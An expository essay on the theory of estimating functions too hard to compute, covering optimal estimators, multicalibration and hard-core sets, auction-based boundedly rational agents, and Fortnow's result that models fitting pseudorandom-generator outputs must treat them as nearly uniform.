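Without advice or solved instances, some functions have no optimal estimator. Suppose the answer for every input of size n is "yes" if the digit of π at position 10^n is a 7, and "no" otherwise. At each size, one of two rivals has zero error: the one that always outputs "yes" or the one that always outputs "no". An optimal estimator must come close to both rivals at every size, so it must determine whether the digit is a 7. If no efficient program can do this, no optimal estimator exists. With one bit of advice for each n, an estimator can be perfect.

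The two gamblers on coin tosses caused the same difficulty in online learning, because one of them was always right about the latest coin. Kosoy's definition therefore does not suit a sequence with one question per size, where 10% would be the natural estimate. It needs many different questions of the same size, so that no constant answer is right about all of them.

### One problem that covers many

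Kosoy also shows that certain problems are complete. If a complete problem has an optimal estimator, then, under some technical conditions, so does every problem in a large class, with the same allowance of advice. One complete problem is deciding whether a given program outputs 1 within 2^k steps. Its class includes every yes-or-no function that a program can compute in exponential time, provided an efficient program can draw the inputs at random, even without their answers.

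The proof translates each input x of the original problem into an input y of the complete one. x and y must have the same answer, and the translation must not turn common inputs into extremely rare ones. It must also be possible to take y and efficiently generate a random x that could have produced it. Otherwise x might contain a clue to the answer that is missing from y, and the best estimate for y would be too crude for x.

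A random instance of the complete problem contains two randomly chosen programs, one to generate an input and one to determine the question. If the programs for a particular problem have 20 bits each, that problem accounts for about one in 2^40 of all instances. An excess error of ε over all instances could then be as large as 2^40 × ε, or about a trillion times ε, on that problem's instances. This factor is constant, so it makes no difference in the limit, but it could matter in practice.

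### Correcting one biased group at a time

Proving that a suitable predictor exists is easier if we fix the tests in advance and let the predictor be somewhat more complex than the tests. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues took this approach in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They wanted predictions of events such as loan repayments to be reliable for every group of people that a simple rule can pick out, including overlapping groups.

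A predictor h is multiaccurate if the average of c(x)(f(x) − h(x)) is between −ε and ε for every test c in the chosen class, where c(x) is 1 inside a group and 0 outside. It is multicalibrated if this also holds separately among the inputs that receive the same estimate. For example, suppose 70% of a group have the answer "yes", and a predictor gives a random half of the group 0.5 and the other half 0.9. Its average estimate for the group is 0.7, which is correct, so this group doesn't violate multiaccuracy. But only 70% of the inputs with an estimate of 0.9 have the answer "yes", so the predictor isn't multicalibrated. In practice, the multicalibration condition applies only to estimates that at least a fraction γ of all inputs receive.

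To build such a predictor, one starts with a constant estimate, looks for a group on which it is biased, shifts the estimates in that group to remove the bias, and repeats. Suppose a simple test divides the inputs into equal halves A and B, the answer is "yes" for 90% of the inputs in A and 50% of those in B, and no test in the class gives any more information about the answer.

| Correction | Estimate on A | Estimate on B | Mean squared error |
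|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All inputs, up 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| A, up 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.19 |
| B, down 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

If a group contains a fraction q of the inputs and its estimates are off by d on average, shifting them by d lowers the mean squared error by qd². When multiaccuracy is violated, qd is greater than ε, so each correction lowers the error by more than ε². The error starts at no more than 0.25 and can't go below zero, so there can be at most 1/(4ε²) corrections, which is 25 for ε = 0.1 and 2,500 for ε = 0.01. For multicalibration, where a correction may affect only part of a set containing a fraction γ of the inputs, the limit is 1/(4γε²) by the same argument.

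These limits don't depend on how hard f is to compute or on how many tests there are. Even if f takes longer than the age of the universe to evaluate, a predictor that combines a limited number of simple tests can have no bias that any test in the class would detect. Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proved this in 2009 for the property now called multiaccuracy.

The argument doesn't provide a fast way to find the biased group. One can try every test, but there may be far too many. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, note that learning the predictor from examples may be computationally hard even when f itself is easy. In their theorems, they count only the time needed to use the finished predictor.

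These conditions can also be described using a test that receives an input with either its true answer or the result of a coin toss that gives "yes" with probability h(x). The predictor passes if the test cannot reliably distinguish the two. In 2021 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues used this idea to define a hierarchy called outcome indistinguishability. At the lowest level, the test receives only the input and the answer, and a predictor that passes is multiaccurate. At the next level, the test also receives the estimate h(x), which corresponds to multicalibration. At higher levels, the test can also query the predictor on a limited number of other inputs or read its full code.

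Kosoy's tests can also take the estimate as input, so an optimal estimator satisfies a form of multicalibration for all efficient tests. But it must be as efficient as the estimators it is compared with, while a multicalibrated predictor may be more complex than the tests it passes.

### A few groups that look like biased coins

When a multicalibrated predictor gives a set of inputs the same estimate, the tests in the class cannot easily distinguish the function on those inputs from a coin of fixed bias. Casacuberta and colleagues use this to split the inputs of any function into on the order of 1/ε groups. In each group that contains at least a fraction γ of the inputs, the function differs by at most ε, on any test in the class, from a coin whose bias is the group's frequency of "yes". The theorem does not cover smaller groups, but together they contain a fraction of order γ/ε of the inputs,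 which is negligible if γ is much smaller than ε.

A program can determine an input's group with a number of tests proportional to 1/ε². Earlier proofs kept splitting groups into smaller ones, and the complexity of the result grew exponentially in 1/ε. The newer constructions avoid this exponential growth by also merging groups.

For the halves A and B, the groups are the halves themselves. A has a coin that gives "yes" 90% of the time, and B has a fair coin. The best estimate for an input is the frequency of "yes" in its group. Theorem 4.4.2 on logical inductors has to assume that a sequence is pseudorandom with some frequency. Here, every function has groups with the corresponding property, because the tests come from a fixed class and the groups can be as complex as that class requires.

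This result strengthens the hard-core lemma, a well-known theorem in complexity theory. Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that a function that is somewhat hard on average must be extremely hard on a sizeable part of its inputs. Suppose every program moderately more complex than the tests gets at least a fraction δ of the inputs wrong. Thomas Holenstein proved in 2005 that there is then a set containing at least a fraction 2δ of the inputs on which no test predicts the answer noticeably better than a coin toss. No larger fraction is possible in general, because guessing at random on a fraction 2δ of the inputs produces an error rate of δ.

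One can build the hard-core set from the groups. From a group with 70% "yes", the set includes all the "no" inputs and a random three sevenths of the "yes" inputs. This selection contains 60% of the group, half "yes" and half "no". A test that predicted these answers much better than chance would distinguish "yes" inputs from "no" inputs, and the group wouldn't look like a coin of fixed bias. For ε = 0.01, Casacuberta and colleagues' formula limits a test to about 52.4% correct answers on this set.

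The construction selects a fifth of A and all of B, which together make up 60% of the inputs. The best efficient guess is "yes" on A and anything on B. This guess is wrong 30% of the time, so δ is 30% and the selected share is exactly 2δ. The original lemma assumes that the function is hard. Casacuberta and colleagues don't need this assumption, because when a function is easy, the groups are almost entirely "yes" or almost entirely "no", and the hard-core sets shrink to almost nothing.

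The groups are more useful for forecasting than the hard-core set because anyone who can run the tests can tell whether an input belongs to A. Nobody can efficiently recognize the selected fifth of A, since every input in the rest of A has the answer "yes", and recognizing those inputs would reveal their answers.

Hardness alone doesn't imply that a single frequency is the best estimate. Casacuberta and colleagues give the example of a random function that is "yes" three quarters of the time when the first bit of the input is 0, and "yes" every time when the first bit is 1. No efficient program can guess the answer noticeably more accurately than one that always guesses "yes", which is right seven times in eight. But an estimator that reads the first bit and outputs 3/4 or 1 accordingly has a mean squared error of 0.094, compared with 0.109 for one that always outputs 7/8.

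*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) extends the hard-core lemma to functions whose values are probabilities instead of "yes" or "no". It also uses a multicalibrated predictor.

### Tests larger than the predictor

The 2009 theorem guarantees a predictor that passes all tests of size s, but the predictor's own size is proportional to s/ε². Size here means the size of a Boolean circuit, a fixed network of logic gates for inputs of n bits. A test slightly larger than the predictor might still reveal a bias in its predictions, so a competitor with slightly more computing power could win bets against it.

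*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that predictors can pass tests much larger than themselves. For any function, any power k and any ε, there is a size s and a predictor of size at most s that passes every test of size up to s^k. For example, with ε = 0.1 and k = 100, a predictor of size at most s passes every test of size up to s^100.

The proof works by repeatedly enlarging the predictor. If a test of size s^k reveals a bias, building that test into the predictor lowers the mean squared error by at least ε². The new predictor has size about s^k, so the next test may have size about s^(k²). The error can fall by that much only a limited number of times, so the process must stop at a predictor that passes. Kosoy's existence proof relies on the same limit when it allows rivals more time.

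Dwork and Tankala choose the predictor's size after the function, which avoids an earlier counterexample that seemed to rule out such predictors. In that counterexample, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan start with any predictor size and describe a function that looks random to every circuit of that size but that a slightly larger circuit can compute exactly. The larger circuit is then a test that distinguishes the predictor from the function.

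For ε = 0.1 and k = 100, the theorem guarantees only that the size s is at most n^(10^300). A circuit that stores the answers to all n-bit inputs needs about 2^n gates, which is below this bound unless n exceeds about 10^303. For shorter inputs, a complete table of answers would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem doesn't establish that a small predictor of this kind exists for inputs of any practical length.

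*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) has since replaced the paper. It includes the earlier results and a short proof that supersimulators exist.

Other recent work uses smaller predictors. Calibrated multiaccuracy requires a predictor to be multiaccurate for every group but calibrated only over all inputs together. According to Dwork and Tankala, this is enough to get hard-core sets of the best possible size. They also report that the size of known predictors grows like s/ε² for calibrated multiaccuracy, compared with s/ε⁴ for one common form of multicalibration. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, these sizes are 10,000 times s and 100 million times s.

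Ordinary training can also produce multicalibration. Dwork and Tankala describe a 2024 result that a neural network with the lowest squared error possible for its size is multicalibrated, except at a limited number of "unlucky" sizes. This is again because the error can't drop substantially at many different sizes. The result concerns the best network of each size, which training may not find.

### Where solved instances come from

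In practice, learning the estimates with any of these methods requires examples with known answers. The simplest way to get them is to compute the answers directly. In a group where 70% of the answers are "yes", estimating that frequency with a standard error of 0.01 takes 0.21/0.01² = 2,100 random inputs. If each answer takes a day of computing, the estimate takes 2,100 computer-days, and it then applies to every other input in the group.

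Checking many more groups requires few additional answers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, about 380,000 random examples are enough to measure one predictor's bias on a million tests to within 0.01, with 99% confidence. A billion tests require about 520,000. Searching for a biased group then takes much more computing, because there are a thousand times as many tests to run.

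For some functions, one can choose the answer first and then construct the question. Factoring the product of two large primes is hard, but anyone can choose two primes and multiply them. Similarly, the person who picks x in Kosoy's example can quickly compute both F(x) and the answer, but someone who sees only F(x) and y can't quickly compute the answer. This method can generate unlimited solved instances of a problem that remains hard. A pseudorandom generator also provides them, because whoever knows the seed can compute the output.

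This works only if the constructed questions have the same distribution as the questions that need forecasts. For example, numbers made by multiplying two primes of similar length are a poor sample of all numbers, because most numbers have a small prime factor.

Kosoy's construction also accepts noisy labels. Suppose a circuit has 100 switches, and we want to estimate the fraction of their 2^100 settings that turn on a lamp. There are too many settings to try them all, but testing one at random gives a label, 1 if the lamp turns on and 0 if it doesn't, whose expected value is that fraction. An estimator can learn from one such label for each of many random circuits.

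We know of no such shortcut for the digits of π. Suppose the input is a random position with 100 digits, and we ask whether the digit of π at that position is a 7. Nobody knows how to choose a digit first and then find a distant position where it occurs, and computing even one answer takes too many steps. An optimal estimator exists if we allow advice, but nobody can collect even one labelled example at this size to learn it from.

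## Choosing between options whose payoffs are too hard to compute

An agent that chooses between options usually sees only the outcome of the option it takes, whereas the predictors described so far receive answers regardless of what they predict. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, give the example of an agent that can take either a sure reward of 0.6 or a reward equal to the 10^100th binary digit of π. Standard decision theory can only recommend computing the digit first. But if no feasible computation predicts the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is 0.6, and the theory describes how an agent can learn this over a long sequence of decisions.

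On round t, the agent sees a finite set of options, takes one, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1 before the next round. The set-up doesn't define what rewards the other options would have given. The agent tries to maximize the current round's reward, regardless of the effects on later rounds.

### Why a logical inductor's prices aren't enough

An agent could run a logical inductor and take the option with the highest expected reward according to its prices. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows how this can fail. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a first option worth 0.5 and a second worth 1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market and makes conditional bets, which are void if their condition turns out false. It bets that the reward will be 0.5 if the agent takes the first option and 0 if the agent takes the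 second. The agent therefore takes the first option. The trader's bets on that option are accurate and its bets on the other are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same on every round. The market is still a logical inductor, but the agent always takes the worse option.

The agent could explore by taking any option that the market gives a very low probability. In this example, it would then take the better option on all but a small share of rounds. Garrabrant objects that even rare experiments can be disastrous, and that an option may pay differently when the agent takes it as an experiment. In one of his examples, the agent earns 0.005 more by taking the second option, but up to 0.1 more if the market predicts that it will take the first. Because the market can't predict the experiments, the agent sees only the gain of 0.005, so it learns to take the second option and loses the larger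 reward.

Oesterheld turned to research on prediction markets because logical induction resembles one, according to *How to do conceptual research*, which draws on an interview with him. That led him to auctions in which the bidders recommend decisions, and then, with Demski and Conitzer, to the theory of bounded inductive rationality.

### Promises and tests

On each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates the reward eₜ it will receive. A hypothesis likewise gives a recommended option and a promised reward hₜ. The agent works with a fixed list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run in at most on the order of g(t) steps on round t, for some function g.

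The first requirement is that the agent doesn't overestimate its rewards in the long run. For every ε > 0, the average

((e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T)) / T

must be at most ε for all large enough T. This condition alone says nothing about which options to take. An agent that always bets on binary digits of π and alternates between estimates of 0 and 1 meets it, if half the digits are 1s.

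The second requirement concerns hypotheses that predict a higher reward than the agent does. In Oesterheld and colleagues' terms, the agent rejects a hypothesis on round t if the hypothesis's estimate hₜ exceeds the agent's estimate eₜ. A test set M for the hypothesis is a set of rounds on which the agent took the recommended option. The hypothesis's record on M up to round T is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the rounds in M up to T. The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis only finitely often, or if there is a test set on which the record at the rounds of rejection goes to minus infinity. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so an agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis must test it infinitely often to cover it.

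A boundedly rational inductive agent is one that doesn't overestimate and covers every hypothesis on its list. Such an agent can't get stuck in Garrabrant's first example. The hypothesis that recommends the second option with an estimated reward of 1 is always right, so its record never falls below zero and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent therefore estimates 1 on all but finitely many rounds. Since it doesn't overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, which requires taking the better option on nearly every round.

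Promises are necessary because an agent may test different hypotheses on different kinds of rounds. Suppose some rounds offer a choice between 0.2 and 0.4, and others between 0.6 and 0.9. If the agent tests "take the larger number" only on the first kind and "take the smaller number" only on the second, the rules average 0.4 and 0.6, so the worse rule looks better. If the first rule promises 0.4 on the first kind of round and 0.9 on the second, the agent can compare each reward with what the rule promised on that round. Oesterheld and colleagues note that random testing would also remove this bias, but they don't want the theory to depend on a source of randomness.

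### An auction among hypotheses

The algorithm for such an agent holds an auction on every round. Each hypothesis starts with zero wealth and bids the reward it promises or its current wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i on round n.

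Suppose each round offers a sure 0.4 or an option that pays 1 if the digit of π at position 2^t is even and 0 if it is odd. The hypotheses have time for only about t² steps, too few to compute the digit by any known method. One hypothesis recommends the sure reward and promises 0.40. Another recommends the digit and promises 0.45. The table shows four rounds with invented digits, leaving out the allowance:

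| Round | Wealth of digit hypothesis | Its bid | Option taken | Reward | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | digit (even) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.45 | digit (odd) | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.45 | digit (odd) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | sure 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

After two odd digits, the digit hypothesis has too little wealth to win and must wait for its allowance. If this happens around round 1,000 and the hypothesis is second on the list, it can win again on about round 1,800. But if half the digits on its test rounds are even, it gains 0.05 per test on average, and its wealth eventually stops limiting its bids. After 10,000 tests the expected total gain is 500, with a standard deviation of about 50 if the digits behave like coin tosses.

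A hypothesis never pays more than it has, so the total of the agent's estimates can exceed the total of its rewards by at most the total allowance. For the allowance above, this is about 24 over the first million rounds, or an average of 0.000024 per round.

The agent also covers every hypothesis. A hypothesis that stopped winning auctions would still accumulate allowance, and once its wealth reached 1 it could always bid its full promise, so the agent could no longer reject it. A hypothesis that the agent rejects infinitely often must therefore keep winning auctions, and those wins form its test set. Whenever the agent rejects it, its wealth is less than 1. Its wealth is at least its total allowance plus its record, so its record must be below 1 minus its total allowance. This bound goes to minus infinity because the total allowance grows without limit.

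The agent runs only finitely many hypotheses on each round and can add new ones arbitrarily slowly. Its running time is on the order of g(t)·q(t), where q(t) is unbounded but can grow very slowly. If 20 hypotheses are active on round 2^20, the agent has to run 20 programs and find the highest bid. Unlike LIA, it doesn't have to search for prices.

An agent that has at least two options and an estimate below 1 on infinitely many rounds cannot do this within the hypotheses' limit of order g(t). If it could, one hypothesis could run the agent's program on each of those rounds, recommend a different option and promise a payoff of 1. The agent would then reject that hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it.

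Learning can still take a very long time. With the allowance above, hypothesis 10 takes about 1.3 × 10^17 rounds to accumulate the 0.4 it needs to outbid the sure reward for the first time. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) shortens this to about 430 rounds, but it raises the bound on the average overestimate after a million rounds to about 0.003.

### Why the agent comes to value the digit at one half

The theorem about hard-to-compute payoffs uses a time-limited version of Church's randomness. Let y₁, y₂, y₃, … be payoffs with means μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, …, and let a(t) be a time limit. The payoffs are random relative to a(t) if the average of yₜ − μₜ approaches zero over every infinite set of rounds that a program can recognize from the available information in O(a(t)) steps. This information includes anything the options reveal, such as a digit of π that an option's description gives away. The definition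 printed in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* omits the division by the number of rounds, so even fair coin tosses would fail it, but the proof uses averages.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a lower bound on the average reward of an agent that runs in O(a(t)) time and covers all hypotheses that run in O(g(t)) time (Theorem 4). Suppose each round has an option whose mean payoff can be computed in O(g(t)) time, and whose payoffs are random relative to a(t) on the rounds when the agent takes it. In the limit, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of those means.

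If the digits are random in this sense, their mean is 0.5 on every round. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.5 − ε, such as 0.49. If the agent's estimate were below 0.49 infinitely often, the agent would have to test this hypothesis infinitely often. The agent's own program determines the test rounds, so a program can recognize them in on the order of a(t) steps. Randomness then implies that half the digits on those rounds are even in the long run. The hypothesis's record therefore grows by about 0.01 per test and can't go to minus infinity, which contradicts coverage.

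The agent's estimate is therefore at least 0.49 on all but finitely many rounds, and by the same argument at least 0.499, and so on. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must be at least 0.5 in the limit. Taking the sure 0.4 on a tenth of rounds would reduce the average to 0.49, so the share of rounds on which it takes the sure reward must shrink to zero. It may still take the sure reward infinitely often, for example on every round that is a power of 10.

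The payoffs have to be random relative to the agent's time limit, not just the hypotheses' limit. Suppose the agent has time to compute the digits but the hypotheses don't. It could take the sure 0.4 on nearly every round and test the hypotheses that recommend the digit only on rare rounds when the digit is odd. All those tests would fail, so the agent would meet both requirements, even though it could earn an average of 0.7 by taking the digit whenever it is even. The theorem on logical inductors has a similar condition, because its selection rules can use the market's own prices.

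If the payoffs are independent random draws, the same lower bound holds with probability 1, by the law of large numbers. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version for fair-coin payoffs using Claus Schnorr's stricter definition of randomness, under which no efficient betting strategy can win without limit. The version based on selection rules assumes less, so it also covers lopsided sequences like Ville's.

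### What an agent can leave unlearned

A logical inductor can wait for an answer, because the deductive process in its market over sentences eventually settles every decidable claim, whether or not anyone has traded it. The agent here needs a reward only for the option it takes, but it needs that reward before the next round, and its theory has no provision for late rewards. Someone must therefore compute the digit almost at once. On round 100, the digit's position is about 1.3 × 10^30, which is too far out for anyone to compute it in time.

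Now suppose the sure reward is 0.6. The hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.6 is always correct, so the agent's estimate is at least 0.6 on all but finitely many rounds. The agent then never has to test a hypothesis that promises 0.5 for the digit. Among hypotheses that recommend the digit, only those that promise too much can still win the auction. If such a hypothesis is third on the list, with an allowance of 1/(9n), it can win about 16 times on average in the first million rounds, since it loses at least 0.1 per win on average. The agent learns not to take the digit, but it doesn't have to learn how often the digit is even. A logical inductor's price for "the digit is even" would approach 50 cents regardless of the other options, if the digits were pseudorandom relative to its prices.

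Researchers who study repeated choice usually aim for low regret, where regret is how much more the agent would have earned from other options. Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement because the rewards may depend on how the agent chooses. In one example, the first option gives 1/4 plus half the probability that the agent takes it, and the second gives 1/4 plus three quarters of that same probability. An agent that always takes the second option has no regret but earns only 0.25. It would earn 0.75 by always taking the first, but with a regret of 0.25, because the second would then have given 1.

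The theorem gives no bound on how long the average reward takes to get close to its limit, and for π it again depends on an unproved assumption about the digits. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent's estimates are consistent with one another. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could guarantee the kind of coherence that logical inductors have. They conjecture that logical inductors with randomized or pseudorandom choices could be used to build agents that meet their criterion.

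When the rewards depend on another agent of the same kind, the criterion allows many different outcomes. In a two-player game, agents that meet it can settle arbitrarily close to any mix of outcomes that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a fixed choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, one pair of agents can meet the criterion while cooperating on nearly every round, and another pair while mostly defecting.

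## Outputs of a pseudorandom generator: what a trained model can learn

It is only a conjecture that no fast rule can pick out the 7s in the digits of π. By contrast, cryptographers deliberately design computations to make the corresponding conjecture as plausible as possible. A cryptographic pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, proves that a machine-learning model that fits such strings well must treat nearly every bit as a fair coin toss.

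### What security means

A generator G takes a seed of ℓ bits and computes n output bits, where n is greater than ℓ. It is secure if, for every efficient test A, the difference

|Pr(A accepts G(s)) − Pr(A accepts r)|

is negligible, where s is a random seed and r is the result of n fair coin tosses. Negligible means that the difference eventually falls below 1/n^k for every constant k. An efficient test runs in polynomial time and may also use a limited amount of stored advice for each n.

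Suppose a generator turns 128-bit seeds into 1,000-bit outputs. It has at most 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) different outputs, so 1,000 coin tosses would produce one of them with a probability of about 3 × 10^−263. Anyone who could recognize the generator's outputs would therefore almost never mistake coin tosses for one of them. The obvious method is to run the generator on every seed and compare each output with the string being tested. At 10^18 seeds per second, this takes up to 11 trillion years.

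The later bits of an output have definite values, just as distant digits of π do. The first 140 bits usually leave only one possible seed, because the expected number of other seeds that match them by chance is 2^128/2^140, or about 1/4,000. The first 140 bits therefore usually determine the remaining 860. But if the generator is secure, an efficient observer can't predict the next bit noticeably better than chance.

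Nobody has proved that a secure generator exists, and *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) describes such generators as conjectured, though central to cryptography. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby showed in 1999 how to build one from any one-way function, so assuming that one-way functions exist is enough. Proving that a secure generator exists would also prove that P is not equal to NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Checking a proposed seed is easy, so if P equalled NP, finding the seed would be easy too.

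### Models with computable probabilities

A language model takes the text so far and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Fortnow simplifies this by treating text as a string of bits. If a model gives the three bits of "101" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole string is their product, 0.36.

Fortnow calls a distribution computable if an efficient program can calculate, for any string, the total probability of all strings up to that one in dictionary order. He proves that these are exactly the distributions for which an efficient program can calculate next-bit probabilities. A distribution is sampleable if an efficient program can turn coin tosses into strings with the right probabilities. Every computable distribution is sampleable, because a program can choose each bit in turn using its next-bit probabilities.

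If secure pseudorandom generators exist, their outputs are easy to sample by choosing a random seed, but the probabilities of those outputs cannot be computed efficiently. Vinayak Pathak gives a short argument for this in *Paper Review*, a blog post on Fortnow's work. If the probabilities were efficiently computable, a test could accept exactly the strings with a probability above zero. It would accept every output of the generator and almost no random strings, which would break the generator.

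In Fortnow's abstraction, a trained network is a computable distribution that may depend on stored advice, which corresponds to the network's weights. A typical network has only about a hundred layers, but he argues it can carry out any polynomial-time computation by writing down intermediate steps or running code. The abstraction allows at least as much computation as a real network can do, which makes a result about what the network can't learn stronger.

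### Measuring the fit in bits

If a model gives a string x the probability μ(x), its code length for x is log₂(1/μ(x)) bits. A probability of 1/8 corresponds to 3 bits. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how many extra bits a model μ needs on average for strings from a distribution D, compared with a model that uses the true probabilities:

KL(D‖μ) = average over x from D of log₂(D(x)/μ(x)).

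The divergence is zero only if μ and D are the same, and swapping them can change its value. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the model gives heads a probability of 50%, the divergence is 0.119 bits per toss. Swapping the two probabilities makes it 0.126 bits. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to something that can happen.

Language models are usually trained to minimize their average code length on the training data. For strings from D, this average equals the entropy of D (the average code length under the true probabilities) plus KL(D‖μ). The entropy doesn't depend on the model, so a shorter average code length means a lower divergence.

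Suppose the generator in the example gives a different output for each seed. Each output then has true probability 2^−128, while the uniform distribution U gives every 1,000-bit string probability 2^−1,000. The divergence KL(D‖U) is therefore 1,000 − 128 = 872 bits.

| Model | Average code length on outputs | Average code length on coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution of the outputs | 128 bits | infinite |
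| Every bit has a 50% chance of being 1 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Every bit has a 60% chance of being 1 | about 1,029 bits | about 1,029 bits |

These savings can also be expressed as gambling winnings. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on each bit at even odds, dividing all their money between 0 and 1 in proportion to the model's probabilities. They end with 2^1,000 × μ(x) dollars, which is 2^872 dollars if the model uses the true distribution and $1 if it uses the uniform distribution.

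### A good fit forces the model to be nearly uniform

Let D be the output distribution of a secure generator and U the uniform distribution. Suppose μ is a computable distribution whose code lengths never exceed n^k bits for some constant k, and that μ fits the outputs at least as well as U, meaning KL(D‖μ) ≤ KL(D‖U). Fortnow proves that KL(U‖μ) is then negligible (Theorem 6.1). Because U is itself an efficient model, the best-fitting efficient model of this kind fits at least as well as U, so the theorem applies to it.

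The proof compares the model's average code length on outputs with its average on coin tosses. The average on outputs is at most n bits, because the model fits them at least as well as the uniform distribution, whose code length is always n. The average on coin tosses is n + KL(U‖μ). If KL(U‖μ) were not negligible, the average code length would be noticeably longer for coin tosses than for outputs. A test could then calculate a string's code length and accept the string with probability equal to that length divided by n^k. It would accept coin tosses noticeably more often than outputs, which would break the generator.

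A model that gives every bit a 60% chance of being 1 can fit the outputs as well as the uniform distribution does only if they contain at least 55% 1s on average. Its longest code length is about 1,322 bits, for a string of 1,000 zeros. If it did fit that well, the test in the proof, with 1,322 in place of n^k, would accept about 77.9% of coin-toss strings and at most 75.6% of outputs. A secure generator doesn't allow such a gap, so this model must fit the outputs worse than the uniform distribution does.

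The test is no harder to compute than the model's own probabilities, so ordinary cryptographic security is enough here. The theorem on distant digits of π, by contrast, needs the digits to be pseudorandom relative to market prices that take more than polynomial time to compute.

The same comparison shows that no efficient model of this kind can have an average code length on outputs noticeably below 1,000 bits. Recovering the seed would save 872 bits per string, but an efficient model can't expect to save even a small fraction of one bit.

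Memorizing outputs hardly helps. A model that has stored a billion of them could encode each in about 128 bits, but a new output matches a stored one with a probability of only about 3 × 10^−30, so the average saving is less than 3 × 10^−27 bits per string. Strictly, "negligible" only makes sense for a family of generators whose seeds get longer as n grows. If seeds stayed at 128 bits, trying all of them would count as a constant number of steps, and no such generator would be secure.

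In his blog post *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow compares this to a coin flip, which people treat as random because the physics is too complicated to work out. The theorem shows that an efficient model can do no better than treat a generator's outputs as random.

### Models that rule some strings out

The limit on code lengths is a condition on what Fortnow calls max-entropy, the longest code length a model gives to any string. Without this condition, the conclusion can fail because of a single string. For example, a model that gives zero probability to the string of 1,000 zeros and equal probabilities to all other strings of that length is practically uniform, but KL(U‖μ) is infinite.

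Neural networks normally meet the condition because their last step, the softmax function, turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Token i with score zᵢ gets a probability proportional to e^(zᵢ). With 100,000 tokens and every score between −20 and 20, even the least likely token has a code length of at most about 74 bits.

Corollary 6.3 drops the condition and reaches a slightly weaker conclusion. Its proof mixes a tiny amount of the uniform distribution into the model:

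μ′(x) = (1 − 2^−n)μ(x) + 2^−2n.

Every string now has a code length of at most 2n bits (2,000 in the example). Mixing multiplies each string's probability by at least 1 − 2^−n, so it increases the average code length on outputs by a negligible amount. KL(U‖μ′) is then negligible by the argument for Theorem 6.1.

The statistical distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. By Pinsker's inequality, it is at most the square root of half their KL divergence. Since μ′ is also extremely close to μ, the statistical distance between μ and the uniform distribution is negligible. Unlike KL divergence, statistical distance barely changes if a model rules out a few strings.

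### Frequencies other than one half

Fortnow states the theorem for generators that imitate fair coins. Pathak's version replaces the uniform distribution with any computable distribution ν that efficient tests can't distinguish from D. The test in the proof then uses log₂(ν(x)/μ(x)) instead of the code length alone. If μ fits D at least as well as ν, and the code lengths of both are polynomially bounded, then KL(ν‖μ) is negligible.

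The same argument applies to frequencies other than 50%. Suppose we group the 1,000 output bits into pairs and write a 1 for each pair that contains at least one 1. The resulting 500-bit string looks like tosses of a coin with a 75% chance of landing 1. A model that always predicts a 50% chance of 1 needs 500 bits to encode the string, and one that always predicts 75% needs about 406 on average. The true distribution needs at most 128. The best efficient model therefore has to learn the frequency, which saves 94 bits, but it can't get noticeably below 406.

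Pathak's version gives no conclusion when D has no computable lookalike. One of Fortnow's examples is a string made of f(x) followed by x, where f is a one-way function and x is random. A test can check whether the two parts match, so they would also have to match in a lookalike, and its next-bit probabilities could then be used to invert f. If x comes first, a model can read x and compute f(x). So whether a next-bit model can predict the second part may depend only on which part comes first.

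### The best model may be impossible to find

Theorem 6.1 applies to models that already fit well, and doesn't establish whether training would produce one. A model can easily fit the outputs worse than the uniform distribution does, by learning accidental patterns in its training data. Suppose a model estimates the frequency of 1s separately at each of the 1,000 positions, using 100 training strings. Encoding a new output with this model will typically take about 7 more bits than with the uniform distribution. The theorem as stated doesn't apply to this model, but its proof still shows that KL(U‖μ) exceeds those 7 bits by at most a negligible amount.

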